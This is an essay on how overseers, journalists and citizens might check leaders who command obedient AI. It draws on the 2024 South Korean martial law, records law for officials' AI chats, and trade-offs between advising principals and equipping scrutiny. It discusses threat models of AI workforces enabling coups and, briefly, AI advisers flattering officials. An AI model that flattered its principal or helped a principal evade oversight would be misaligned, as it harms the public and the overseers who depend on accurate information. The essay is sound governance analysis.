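# Using AI to help overseers and the public check those who command obedient AI

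## Obedient AI, the people who command it and the people who check them

Obedient AI reliably does what its principal (the person or body instructing it, such as a chief executive or a president) tells it to do, whether or not the instruction is good. Much work on AI safety aims at this reliability, since a system that misreads or ignores its instructions can cause harm that nobody wanted. But the safety of a system that follows instructions perfectly depends on the people who give them. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives the extreme case: an AI system that obeys a leader staging a coup is a catastrophe, however well its developers aligned it.

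One remedy is to improve the advice that principals get. Another is to give AI tools to the boards, legislatures, regulators, journalists and citizens who watch those principals. People disagree about which deserves more effort.

### The people and the tools

In one hypothetical case, a technology company has replaced most of its senior engineers with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which write software as the chief executive directs. In another, an interior ministry uses agents to sort case files and draft decisions as the minister directs. The agents in both cases are faithful AI, and the chief executive and the minister are their principals.

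An overseer is a person or body with a recognised duty to check a principal. The company's board of directors has a duty to check the chief executive, and a parliamentary committee has a duty to check the minister. The public is the citizens, journalists and civic groups who watch principals but have no formal power over them, such as a reporter who investigates the company or an association that asks the ministry for its AI contracts. Both overseers and the public know less about the agents' work than the principal does, a gap that economists call information asymmetry.

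An epistemic tool is an AI tool that helps people find out, check or forecast what is true. A company director could use one to search the agents' logs for instructions that contradict what the chief executive told the board. The parliamentary committee could use one to compare thousands of the ministry's decisions with the law that the minister claims to apply.

### What obedience removes

Large undertakings have always needed large staffs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their staff that the work is at least tolerable. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out, and this dependence spreads power through a society even where no law requires it. People who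 think an order is wrong can refuse it, carry it out slowly or tell someone outside, but an AI workforce that only obeys does none of these things.

Such a workforce can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that limits would hurt productivity. The finished system will therefore do things that are legal but wrong, including things that could later help a coup. In a military scenario, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict.

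These scenarios assume that AI is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and that governments and armies give it important roles. Some of this has begun. According to Forethought's policy paper, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in the fighting with Iran.

Developers could restore part of the lost check by training government systems to follow the law ahead of instructions, a proposal known as law-following AI. Forethought favours the proposal but lists questions its supporters still have to answer, such as which laws should bind the system and how it should judge that an action would probably break one. Another difficulty is that a powerful principal may have a say in the training.

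### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand that martial law end. His plan depended on many people, some of whom were slow to act.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reconstructs what several officers did. The helicopters carrying troops needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to enter the airspace over Seoul. He refused three times, first at 22:46, because the callers would not say clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. Lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02, so the soldiers who came by air had 82 minutes to prevent the vote instead of the two hours they might have had.

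Other refusals came from military lawyers. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the servers of the National Election Commission, the command's legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that the seizure would be unlawful. An opposition lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) said the servers survived because the soldiers there passively resisted. Their resistance was only partial, since they also took duty officers' telephones and photographed the computer system. In the Army's 1st Corps, another legal officer reported that the orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops while others did.

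Many people obeyed. Soldiers broke windows to get into the Assembly building, and police blocked its gates. The Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief because, as Newsday reported, he had carried out orders that he knew were unlawful. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who made one of the most celebrated refusals, is now a defendant in a criminal court. He had been ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, and in Won's account he told his troops not to cross the bridge that leads to it. A first special prosecutor accepted that he had refused or stalled and did not charge him, but a second team indicted him in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* gives the prosecutors' grounds, which are that Cho had told units to take batons and head for the Assembly, and that he did not promptly withdraw them after the order to remove lawmakers. His lawyers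 reply that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept his men at the bridge to avoid a confrontation.

The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to both resistance by citizens and "passive performance of duties by military and police forces", according to the English text in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of civilians blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers over the walls. Nobody can separate the two causes, and the vote might have succeeded without the delay. But if a faithful AI system had held Colonel Kim's post, with the president's office as its principal, it would have cleared the first request at 22:46.

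Replacing human staff with obedient AI can also have benefits. Won grants that in ordinary times it is hard, and not even desirable, for low-ranking officials to question their orders. Staff who can stall an unlawful decree can also stall an elected government's lawful programme, and a leader freed from that resistance may use the freedom well. But the change removes a check that worked without anyone first having to find out what the leader was doing.

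South Korea's officials could also testify about what they had been told. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who had commanded the army's special forces, told an Assembly session that the president had ordered him by telephone to drag out the people inside. The Korea Times (2025) reported this alongside the former defence minister's denial. The written record was less reliable. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the courts found Yoon had falsified the official martial-law proclamation to hide his failure to consult the cabinet, and had later destroyed the document. The prime minister and other participants could still testify that Yoon had merely informed them of his decision. If AI agents took the general's place, there would be at most a log to examine and no witness to call.

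### Finding out, explaining and punishing

Political scientists use the word accountability for several things that do not always occur together in practice. Goetz and Jenkins (2004), in *Accountability*, summarise Andreas Schedler's 1999 distinction between answerability, which means that power-holders must explain their actions, and enforceability, which means that someone can punish them for poor or criminal conduct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes much the same thing as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

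Scrutiny is the work of finding out and examining what a principal has done or ordered. Anyone can attempt it, and it doesn't require the principal's cooperation. Answerability is the principal's duty to disclose and explain decisions, and it exists only where a law, contract or settled custom creates it. Enforcement power is the ability to stop, reverse or punish what scrutiny reveals.

A reporter who obtains the company's logs has only scrutiny. A board that can demand an explanation from the chief executive, but cannot dismiss him because he holds most of the voting shares, has answerability without much enforcement power. Conversely, a legislature may be able to cut off a programme's money but never learn that it has a reason to. An epistemic tool adds directly to scrutiny, and it can make answerability more demanding, because an overseer who has already read the records is harder to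 put off with a vague reply. It does not add enforcement powers, such as the power to dismiss a minister.

Checks also differ in where they come from. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2017), in *Constraining Governments*, built measures of three kinds for virtually all countries from 1900 onwards:

- Horizontal accountability comes from other state institutions, such as legislatures and courts.
- Vertical accountability comes from citizens, above all as voters. On election day the public does hold a formal power.
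- Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society, which can expose and press but usually have to rely on someone else to impose a penalty.

The scheme describes governments and applies only loosely to companies. Regulators and auditors have roughly the role of courts and legislatures, shareholders vote as citizens do, and the press has the same role in both.

Yoon faced all three kinds. Civilians filled the streets around the Assembly with their phones out. The Assembly voted down martial law and impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and removed him on 4 April 2025, 111 days after it received the case, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Voters then chose his rival in an early election. Criminal penalties took longer. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life for insurrection,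 and he has appealed. On 4 December 2026, two years and a day after the declaration, an appeals court gave him a reduced term of 23 years for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

These dates indicate a limit on what overseers with AI tools can hope to replace. Colonel Kim's refusals took effect within the hour, whereas courts and committees mostly work after the event. They therefore restrain a principal chiefly when the abuse unfolds slowly or the prospect of exposure deters him. Forethought acknowledges a similar limit in the tools it recommends for citizens, which would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons but could matter a great deal where checks erode gradually.

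### The chain from record to consequence

For an overseer or the public to check what a principal did with faithful AI, six things have to happen.

1. A record exists. The most direct kind is a prompt record, a stored copy of what someone typed or said to an AI system. AI agents also write down their reasoning and actions as they work, and Forethought thinks they are in principle much easier to audit than people for that reason. But government contracts often forbid the AI company to retain any data, and then a record survives only if the government itself keeps one.
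2. Someone outside the principal's control obtains it. Military and intelligence work is often secret, and legislatures often lack access.
3. Someone analyses it. A ministry's agents may produce more text in a day than a committee's staff could read in a year, and epistemic tools have their most obvious use here.
4. Someone verifies the finding. A suspicious instruction may have an innocent explanation, and a tool may simply be wrong.
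5. The finding reaches people who can act on it, whether directors, judges or voters.
6. They act, and the action takes hold.

The check fails if any link breaks. In South Korea, the last link has broken before. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that in 1952 the Assembly also resolved to lift martial law, and the president ignored it. The lawmakers already knew what was happening, so better analysis would not have helped them.

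An example with invented figures shows why this matters for where to spend effort. Suppose that each of the six links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Now suppose that one link, obtaining the record, holds only one time in ten, while the other five stay at nine in ten. The chain then holds about 6 per cent of the time. Making the analysis perfect raises that to not quite 7 per cent, while obtaining the record half the time raises it to about 30 per cent. Obtaining the record is the binding constraint in this example, meaning that improving anything else changes little. Whether the binding constraint on real overseers is more often missing information or missing power is an open question.

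Real links are not independent either. A principal who expects punishment has a strong reason to avoid leaving a record, and a president who can give an order over a secret telephone line may well prefer that to signing a written one. Stronger enforcement can therefore weaken the first link, unless someone other than the principal decides whether the AI system keeps its log.

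## Choosing between advising principals and equipping overseers

Overseers can check a principal only if six links hold, from the record to the consequence. Advising the principal looks much simpler. If a minister's AI adviser points out that an order will do harm and the minister drops it, nobody has to obtain a record, publish a finding or win a vote.

But advice prevents harm only when the minister would not give the order if she understood its effects. She must also consult the adviser before she decides, and heed its advice. Scrutiny matters most where the principal's interests conflict with other people's, because a principal who gains from the harm has no reason to stop once he understands it. For scrutiny to work, overseers must see the harm in time, and someone must have the power to act.

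It is often hard to tell which kind of harm a case involves. A good forecaster might have warned President Yoon that the Assembly would vote down martial law within hours. He might then have dropped the plan or sent the troops earlier. The forecast would have been equally useful for either, so its effect would have depended on what he wanted. He also had a cabinet to advise him but did not consult it.

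### The case for better advice

An AI adviser can influence a decision before it is made, which matters most when nobody can undo the result, as with a military strike. It can also work in secret domains, because a system on a classified network can have access to the same information as a general, while journalists and most legislators cannot. It needs only one user, whereas a tool for citizens may need millions. In an essay on how AI could improve or damage people's understanding of the world, Forethought imagines automated briefings for high-stakes decisions and a "guardian coach" that flags, in real time, actions the user might later regret.

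Finnveden's *What's important in AI for epistemics* also considers who will hold power when AI first becomes able to transform the economy. Finnveden expects the actors with access to the best models to have a big advantage in building tools for finding out what is true. He especially wants those actors to decide well, so he hopes to impress them early with what the tools can do. If a few people are going to make the decisions anyway, improving their judgement is a direct way to improve the outcome.

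The weak point of advising principals is that they may not listen. Red Analysis' *Visual Tools and Design for Foresight Products* (2012) describes getting clients to heed a warning as crucial and very difficult. Intelligence specialists have thought it so difficult that they did not count it as part of the analyst's job. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* observes that people who overrate their own judgement are likely to dismiss other ways of reaching conclusions. These are impressions from practice, not measurements, but they suggest that the principals who most need an adviser may be the least likely to use one.

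An adviser can also fail by pleasing its user. Forethought's policy paper proposes tests of whether government AI systems flatter officials or give way under pressure, and describes current methods of measuring this as insufficient. Senior officials who rely heavily on AI to plan for different futures may also lose the skill and consider only the options the AI lists. A foresight practitioner, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, argued that the main value of such planning often comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think.

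### Hadshar's case for wider understanding

Scrutiny does not depend on the principal's goodwill. Even if a chief executive would never ask an AI system whether he is misleading the board, the directors can ask one. Scrutiny can also deter a principal from giving an order that he expects overseers to find, though no record will show that it did.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a broader argument in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (April 2026). She argues that control of information has played a large part in the erosion of democracies and in coups, where officers try to work out which side others will join. She expects information to matter more than it used to, because AI could make public understanding much better than it has ever been.

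She then asks what would follow if everyone correctly understood their own interests. A leader who wanted to concentrate power would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for it, unless the majority stood to gain. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would resist more firmly. For example, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding if voters saw that this served them.

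Hadshar concedes that an executive could still be strong enough to present the public with a fait accompli, or could collude with powerful private actors. She answers the first concern by asking why people failed to anticipate the danger and coordinate against it. This answer is weakest where an AI workforce lets the executive move quickly without anyone's cooperation. The argument also assumes that people act on what they learn, but field trials that told voters about their politicians' conduct have often changed few votes.

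Hadshar thinks universal understanding is probably unnecessary. Some tools are useful only when most people use and trust them, but others could work with only a few users. Journalists could use automated investigation of public sources. Academics, lawyers and economists could use their existing influence better by checking where claims come from. This is the most useful part of the argument for anyone deciding whom to equip, because a few hundred reporters and lawyers are much easier to reach than an electorate. But narrow adoption also helps the rival strategy of advising principals. Hadshar's examples include reflection tools for a handful of key decision-makers.

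She also argues that people can build such tools without waiting for legislation. The tools might still work, she adds, if governments and AI companies turned against safety policy, so having them makes it less likely that all the efforts fail at once.

Hadshar warns that her note gives only the optimistic side. She wrote it in half an hour and emphasised the case in favour because she expected others to make the case against. She credits the scepticism of Ben Stewart and John Bridge with prompting it. The note is best read as a list of mechanisms that could work, with no estimate of how often they would.

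### What the tools would do

Most of the tools Hadshar mentions come from sketches Forethought published to encourage people to build them. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) covers tools for judging what to trust, including two that suit overseers well.

Reliability tracking would rate public figures on their past statements. The system would collect and date a person's statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened and the promises with what the person did. Users would get a separate rating for each kind and could inspect the method. A committee could see, for example, that a minister's statistics are usually right but that she rarely delivers the reports she promises. Forethought estimates the cost at between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It expects cost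 to be less of a problem than public indifference, attacks on the ratings by unreliable figures, and lawsuits.

Provenance tracing would follow a claim back to its origin. A tool would break a document into single claims, follow the citations behind each one, infer missing links where it can, and score the sources, checking for any that only cite each other. Suppose the minister tells the committee that her agents decide 98 per cent of cases correctly. The tool might trace the figure through a press release and a consultant's report to a test that the vendor ran on cases it had chosen itself. The main technical risk is that a model's small errors accumulate along a long chain.

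Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes tools for understanding what powerful actors are doing and what may happen next. Automated open-source investigation would compare each news story with a database on people and organisations, then report likely motives and competing explanations. Forecasting tools would turn a loose question into precise ones and estimate the odds. Scenario tools would simulate hundreds of futures and report where they diverge.

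Of these, forecasting has the clearest way to improve, because events eventually show who was right. Investigation is harder because people often hide the most in the situations where it would be most valuable, and wider use of it would encourage them to reveal information selectively. Forethought's best guess is that the gains from public information alone outweigh this, but it is not confident.

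Forethought expects most of the benefit of tools for judging trustworthiness to come from deterrence. If speakers know that a lie will make them look bad, fewer will lie, and it becomes sensible to be honest even with people who never use the tools. This is plausible, but it depends on a bad rating harming the speaker, and it would do little harm to a minister whose party will defend her regardless.

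### Proposals for government, and doubts about them

In July 2026 Forethought applied similar thinking to governments' own use of AI. Its proposals for the United States include:

- complete logs of government AI use, which the law would treat as federal records
- automatic alerts to courts or congressional committees when an AI system behaves suspiciously
- more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine AI in national security
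- stronger protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress
- training, technical staff and custom AI tools for lawmakers and judges
- an independent group that tracks executive orders and purchases of AI and files requests for records.

The same paper calls for government models to be honest and resistant to manipulation, so Forethought does not treat advice and scrutiny as alternatives. Work by civic groups is easy to start because it needs no permission, but Forethought's main worry is how much difference it will make. It may also be hardest in classified domains, which may matter most. Forethought also admits that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and takes seriously the argument that a democracy must be able to survive foreign competition.

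*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) raises a more sweeping objection. It argues that AI erodes democratic institutions even when used exactly as designed, because its main features conflict with the cooperation, transparency and accountability those institutions need. On this view, a parliament that adopted AI to check a ministry would damage itself. The danger is real, since a committee that merely forwards a model's findings is no longer deliberating. But a committee that refuses the tools does not stop the ministry from using them, so the objection is stronger against using AI in government at all than against giving it to overseers once the government has it.

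A reader commenting on Forethought's essay suggested that most of the work may lie in getting people to want an accurate picture, since people who feel threatened tend to believe whatever keeps their group together. Better tools do little to change that, which is a reason to start with auditors, reporters and opposition lawmakers, whose jobs already reward them for finding things out.

### Which checks erode first

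A tool is useful only while its user can still act, so the most urgent tools are those for whichever institution would-be autocrats usually weaken first, whether that is the press or the legislature.

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, studied 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. They compared 31 indicators of the three kinds of accountability in pairs. If one indicator was higher than the other in more than half of the observations, they inferred that it fell later. Horizontal accountability, from courts and legislatures, tended to fall first, followed by diagonal accountability, from the media and civil society, and then vertical accountability, from elections. The researchers had expected diagonal accountability to fall first.

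The order varies. The media and civil society lost ground earlier in countries with long democratic experience than in newer democracies, and later in episodes since 1994 than in earlier periods. Sato and colleagues' revised study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), found the same general order in 63 episodes, and a very similar sequence whether or not democracy survived.

The 2022 study also reports that episodes which began with weaker executive oversight or weaker legislative powers to investigate typically ended in the breakdown of democracy. This is little evidence that either is a warning sign, because 62 of the 69 episodes ended that way, so almost any early event would typically have preceded breakdown. The seven surviving democracies are also too few to show what saved them.

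Other research gives more prominence to the press. Boese and colleagues (2022), in *State of the world 2021*, counted the countries where each aspect of democracy had worsened over ten years. Repression of civic organisations had worsened in 44 countries, more than almost any other indicator, and government censorship of the media was the second most common decline. Measures such as the independence of high courts and oversight of the executive had worsened in 25 to 32 countries. These figures show how widespread each kind of attack is, not how early it comes, and they include countries that were already autocracies. This does not entirely remove the disagreement, because the University of Gothenburg's *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground*, about the same research programme, describes freedom of expression as often the first thing under attack.

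The findings of Sato and colleagues suggest that most democracies should equip legislatures and auditors early, because no tool can restore a committee's right to summon a minister after the government has removed it. This may already be urgent in the United States. Bummel reports that V-Dem, the institute behind these data, found in its 2026 assessment that legislative constraints were the worst affected part of American democracy and at their lowest in over a century. The uncertainty about the order is also a reason to equip the press, since a government that has captured its legislature may not yet have captured every newspaper.

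### An example with invented figures

Suppose a principal is about to give 100 harmful orders, of which 40 are misjudgements and 60 are self-serving. He consults his adviser half the time, so it sees 20 of the misjudgements, and it corrects half of those, stopping 10 orders. Scrutiny stops 15 of the 100 orders, whatever their motive. Overseers could reach that figure by detecting half of the orders and acting effectively on 30 per cent of those they detect.

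In general, the share of harmful orders that advice stops is

m × c × h

where m is the share that are misjudgements, c is how often the principal consults the adviser, and h is how often the advice then corrects the mistake. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, so scrutiny breaks even with advice when it stops 10 per cent of harmful orders. If scrutiny stays at 15 per cent, advice catches up once the principal consults the adviser three times in four, or once misjudgements make up 60 of the 100 orders. Even a perfect adviser that the principal always heeded would stop only 40.

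Overseers stop fewer orders when some are kept secret from them. If they stop 15 per cent of the orders they can see, but a third of all orders are secret, they stop only 10 per cent of the total and no longer stop more than advice to principals does. Scrutiny might therefore work much better than advice in a ministry of transport but worse in an intelligence agency, where more orders are secret.

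Overseers sometimes block or delay good decisions, and the figures so far leave out the damage this does. Suppose the principal also gives 900 good orders and scrutiny blocks 1 per cent of them. If losing a good order does as much damage as carrying out a harmful one, the nine lost orders reduce the benefit of scrutiny from 15 to 6, which is less than the benefit of advice. The two benefits are equal if scrutiny blocks five good orders, or about 0.6 per cent. Most delays do less damage than losing an order. If each does a tenth as much, scrutiny could delay 50 good orders, or nearly 6 per cent, before its benefit fell to that of advice.

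Good orders usually outnumber harmful ones, so a small rate of false alarms can matter as much as a large improvement in detection. An adviser can also do hidden harm by talking a principal out of a good decision or helping a self-serving principal succeed. If it saved five harmful schemes that would otherwise have failed, its net benefit would halve.

The example counts every harmful order equally, which probably favours advice. One successful order to suspend elections could do more damage than all 40 misjudgements together. But a single misjudged order to launch missiles could be worse still, and overseers would learn of it too late. Nobody has measured these quantities for principals who command AI, so the arithmetic is useful only for identifying which of them would change the decision.

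### When principals get the tools too

Principals can also use any tool that is available to everyone. Forethought calls its own strategic awareness tools double-edged, and expects their main users to be governments, companies and other organisations before ordinary citizens. If the tools keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest actors will have the best ones. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how an actor could use better information to gain money or political influence, and so stay ahead. The same essay warns that people may come to trust some tools early on without good reason. An overseer who relied on a tool built by an ally of the principal might be worse off than with no tool.

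The objection is stronger for some tools than for others. A forecast of how the Assembly will vote is as useful to a president planning a coup as to the lawmakers resisting him, perhaps more so. But he would learn little from a tool that searches logs for unlawful orders, because he already knows what he ordered. Large organisations and intelligence agencies can already pay for skilled analysts, while a local newspaper cannot, so cheap investigation may narrow the gap in what they can find out, even if both sides get it. Principals will use AI to conceal what they do, which reduces the gain. Anyone funding tools for overseers therefore has reason to begin with those that examine past conduct and to be more careful with those that help people plan.

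The two strategies can also be combined. In the example, the adviser stops 10 of the 100 harmful orders. Scrutiny then stops 15 per cent of the remaining 90, or 13.5, for a total of 23.5. The strategies overlap very little because the adviser deals only with misjudgements, and most of the remaining orders are self-serving.

Advising principals and equipping overseers can still conflict, since a principal's conversation with an AI adviser may be evidence. He may stop asking frank questions if overseers can read it, but if they can't, he can use the adviser to plan how to avoid them. Suppose that opening the conversations to overseers cuts his use of the adviser from half of his decisions to a quarter. The adviser then stops only 5 of 100 harmful orders, scrutiny stops about 14 of the remaining 95, and the total falls to about 19. That is still more than either strategy achieves alone, and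 access to the conversations might well raise the share that scrutiny stops.

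## Obtaining records of what principals told their AI

Overseers can read a principal's conversations with an AI system only if somebody kept them. The prompt record may be on a government server, in an account with an AI company or on someone's own telephone. Whether an outsider can get it depends on five questions:

1. Did anyone store the exchange?
2. Who holds the copy?
3. Does the law count it as a record?
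4. How long must the holder keep it?
5. Does an exemption allow the holder to refuse?

Whether an AI tool saves a chat can depend on whether the employee logged in. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* advises public ports in Washington State to consider requiring staff to log in to a designated account so that the tool saves their chats. When staff use their own separate accounts, the officer who answers records requests may be unable to search them.

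### The British rules

Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that public authorities hold, subject to exemptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the Act in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, says in its 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that the Act covers the prompts staff give AI tools at work and whatever the tools generate for them. If a tool keeps past conversations, they are recorded information, and an authority that receives a relevant request must search the tool. It cannot withhold an AI system's answer merely because the answer is wrong. The ICO also tells authorities to move official material from the tool into their own records system and set a suitable retention period.

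These rules cover conversations about public business. But the duty to search applies only to conversations that the tool has kept, and the Act does not oblige anyone to make a record. Once a request has arrived, deliberately destroying information to defeat it is a crime. Before then, an authority has much more freedom to delete. Ministers can also refuse to release what they hold under the Act's exemptions for policy formulation and frank advice, although the public interest in disclosure can override both.

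### The American memo

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal agency records, and the Federal Records Act governs which records agencies must keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* interprets only the Federal Records Act, but it also affects requesters, because they cannot obtain a chat that an agency has already deleted.

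The National Archives sent the memo to agencies on 21 August 2026. Its main point is that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". This is based on the legal definition of a federal record, which has two conditions. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business, and it must have preserved the information, or have good reason to, as evidence of what the government did or for its informational value. A prompt that an employee types at work may meet only the first condition.

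To decide whether material is a record, an agency considers whether it used the material in official business, relied on it in making a decision, circulated it, brought it into its own systems, controlled it, or needs it for business or legal reasons. A prompt is likely to be a record if someone saved it in an agency system and either circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. In the memo's example of a likely non-record, an employee asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper, but her assignment changes and she never shares the answers, uses them or copies them into an agency system.

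An agency has not necessarily "received" material generated by ChatGPT or Claude if it stays only on the company's platform. The agency does receive it when someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.

Logs are treated similarly. An agency may log everything its employees do with AI, but the log does not automatically become a record. The National Archives gives the example of a security department that suspects an employee of misusing resources. Her log becomes a record when the department extracts it and uses it to investigate her. So the clearest case in which an agency must keep a log is one where management is checking a subordinate, and overseers who want to check management have no equivalent example to cite.

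Even a prompt that counts as a record may not last long. If the agency needs it for less than 180 days, and not for financial or legal obligations, it is a transitory record, which the agency can destroy when it is no longer useful. If it goes into making a later record, it is an intermediary record, which the agency can destroy as soon as the later one exists. The prompts behind a draft order might well be intermediary, in which case the agency could destroy them and keep only the order. Agencies need a schedule approved by the Archives before they destroy any record, but no approval to destroy non-records, and each agency is mainly responsible for deciding which is which.

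### Objections to the memo

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) adds that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy.

The memo is defensible, since civil servants have never had to keep every rough note, and an archive of every idle question would be expensive and mostly worthless. The comparison with notes is fair when someone uses a chatbot to think, but much weaker when they use agents to act, because the prompt is then the order itself. The memo's list of common uses covers research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions, but not agents that carry out instructions. The Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

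The British and American rules can lead to different results for the same chat. Suppose an aide to the interior minister asks a chatbot on its website how to slow down residence applications without changing the law. She reads the answer, phones her staff with instructions and saves nothing, but the AI company keeps the chat. Under the ICO's guidance, the ministry would have to search her account if someone asked for the conversation, and would need an exemption to withhold it. An American agency could argue that no record exists because it never received the chat, and that argument is stronger the less an official saves. A critic could reply that the aide relied on the chat in making a decision, which is one of the memo's tests, but the agency would be the first to judge that reply.

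Some American states are stricter than the federal government. In Indiana, a state employee's AI conversations in the course of their duties are public records, according to the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*. This applies even on personal accounts, which state policy forbids employees to use for work. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* says that North Carolina's retention rules apply to prompts as well as outputs. The University of Washington is closer to the federal approach, treating prompts and outputs as drafts and asking staff to export only those they will rely on for a substantive record.

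### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

On 14 January 2025 someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle, who had said publicly he used the chatbot in his job. The requester specified the complete file that OpenAI gives users who export their data.

The department refused on 11 February. It accepted that it held relevant information but said that extracting it would cost more than £600, the limit for central government departments, equivalent to 24 hours of work. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), the export mixed personal and official conversations and included a file of technical data, which staff would have to convert into readable text before they could separate the personal conversations from the official ones. The department said that if the requester asked only for a plain text copy of Kyle's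 official prompts and the replies, staff could take it from a simpler file within the limit.

The narrower request arrived the same day, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records the disclosure on 11 March, eight weeks after the first request. Kyle had apparently asked ChatGPT to draft a speech, explain policy and suggest podcasts he might appear on, according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*. None of this was scandalous, and the legal result matters more than the content. The requester had argued that the history was government data even if Kyle owned the account personally, and the department accepted that he held the official part of the history on its behalf.

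Three days after the disclosure, someone requested the official prompts of four other DSIT ministers. In its *Response* (2025), DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. It called the request vexatious, a legal category that includes requests whose burden is "grossly oppressive", whatever the requester's motives. The department explained that its searches had returned a large volume of data containing material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, although the requester had not asked about Kyle.

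The law thus worked for a precise question about one minister and one tool, but failed when someone tried to compare several ministers. Much of the cost in Kyle's case came from separating official chats from personal ones. If ministers used a separate official account, most of that cost would disappear, along with one reason for refusing requests.

### Kingsland, Georgia

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 American local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), some governments cited legal privileges and refused, a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and many were still searching when Hsieh published in November. Only Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, provided a full export. It contained all 1,974 sessions that the city manager, Lee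 Spell, had held on a free ChatGPT account between November 2023 and September 2026.

The export let Hsieh trace a law back to its prompt. On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council passed the ordinance less than three months later by three votes to none, and one member praised whoever had put it together. Spell had also asked the chatbot to reword an email so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. That prompt doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it is a good reason to look further, and the finished email alone would not have provided one.

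Kingsland's export was possible because Spell used a single account that had saved everything for almost three years, and because he handed over the whole history without separating it. Fewer than 1% of the governments Hsieh approached had done the same by November. The share may rise as the others finish searching, but officials with something to hide are probably less forthcoming than Spell.

Other requesters have had mixed results, as the media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Reporters in Washington State used the state's records law to obtain city workers' AI chats, which revealed alleged bid-rigging. They also found that half of a mayor's letter seeking funds for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. Texas's transportation department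 released many of its employees' conversations. But the federal housing department refused to release the prompts behind its policies, citing an exemption that protects internal deliberation, and the city of Colorado Springs cited a similar exemption to withhold its mayor's chats.

Zansberg concludes that existing law generally favours disclosure, but as of September 2026 no court had published a decision on whether it covers officials' conversations with chatbots. In a summary of his article in Reason, he expects future disputes to be about poor record retention, high costs and claims of privilege.

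### The president's conversations with Grok

With Elon Musk present, Donald Trump spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, about his presidency and legacy. An official who was there described the session to TIME, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (AFP, 2026).

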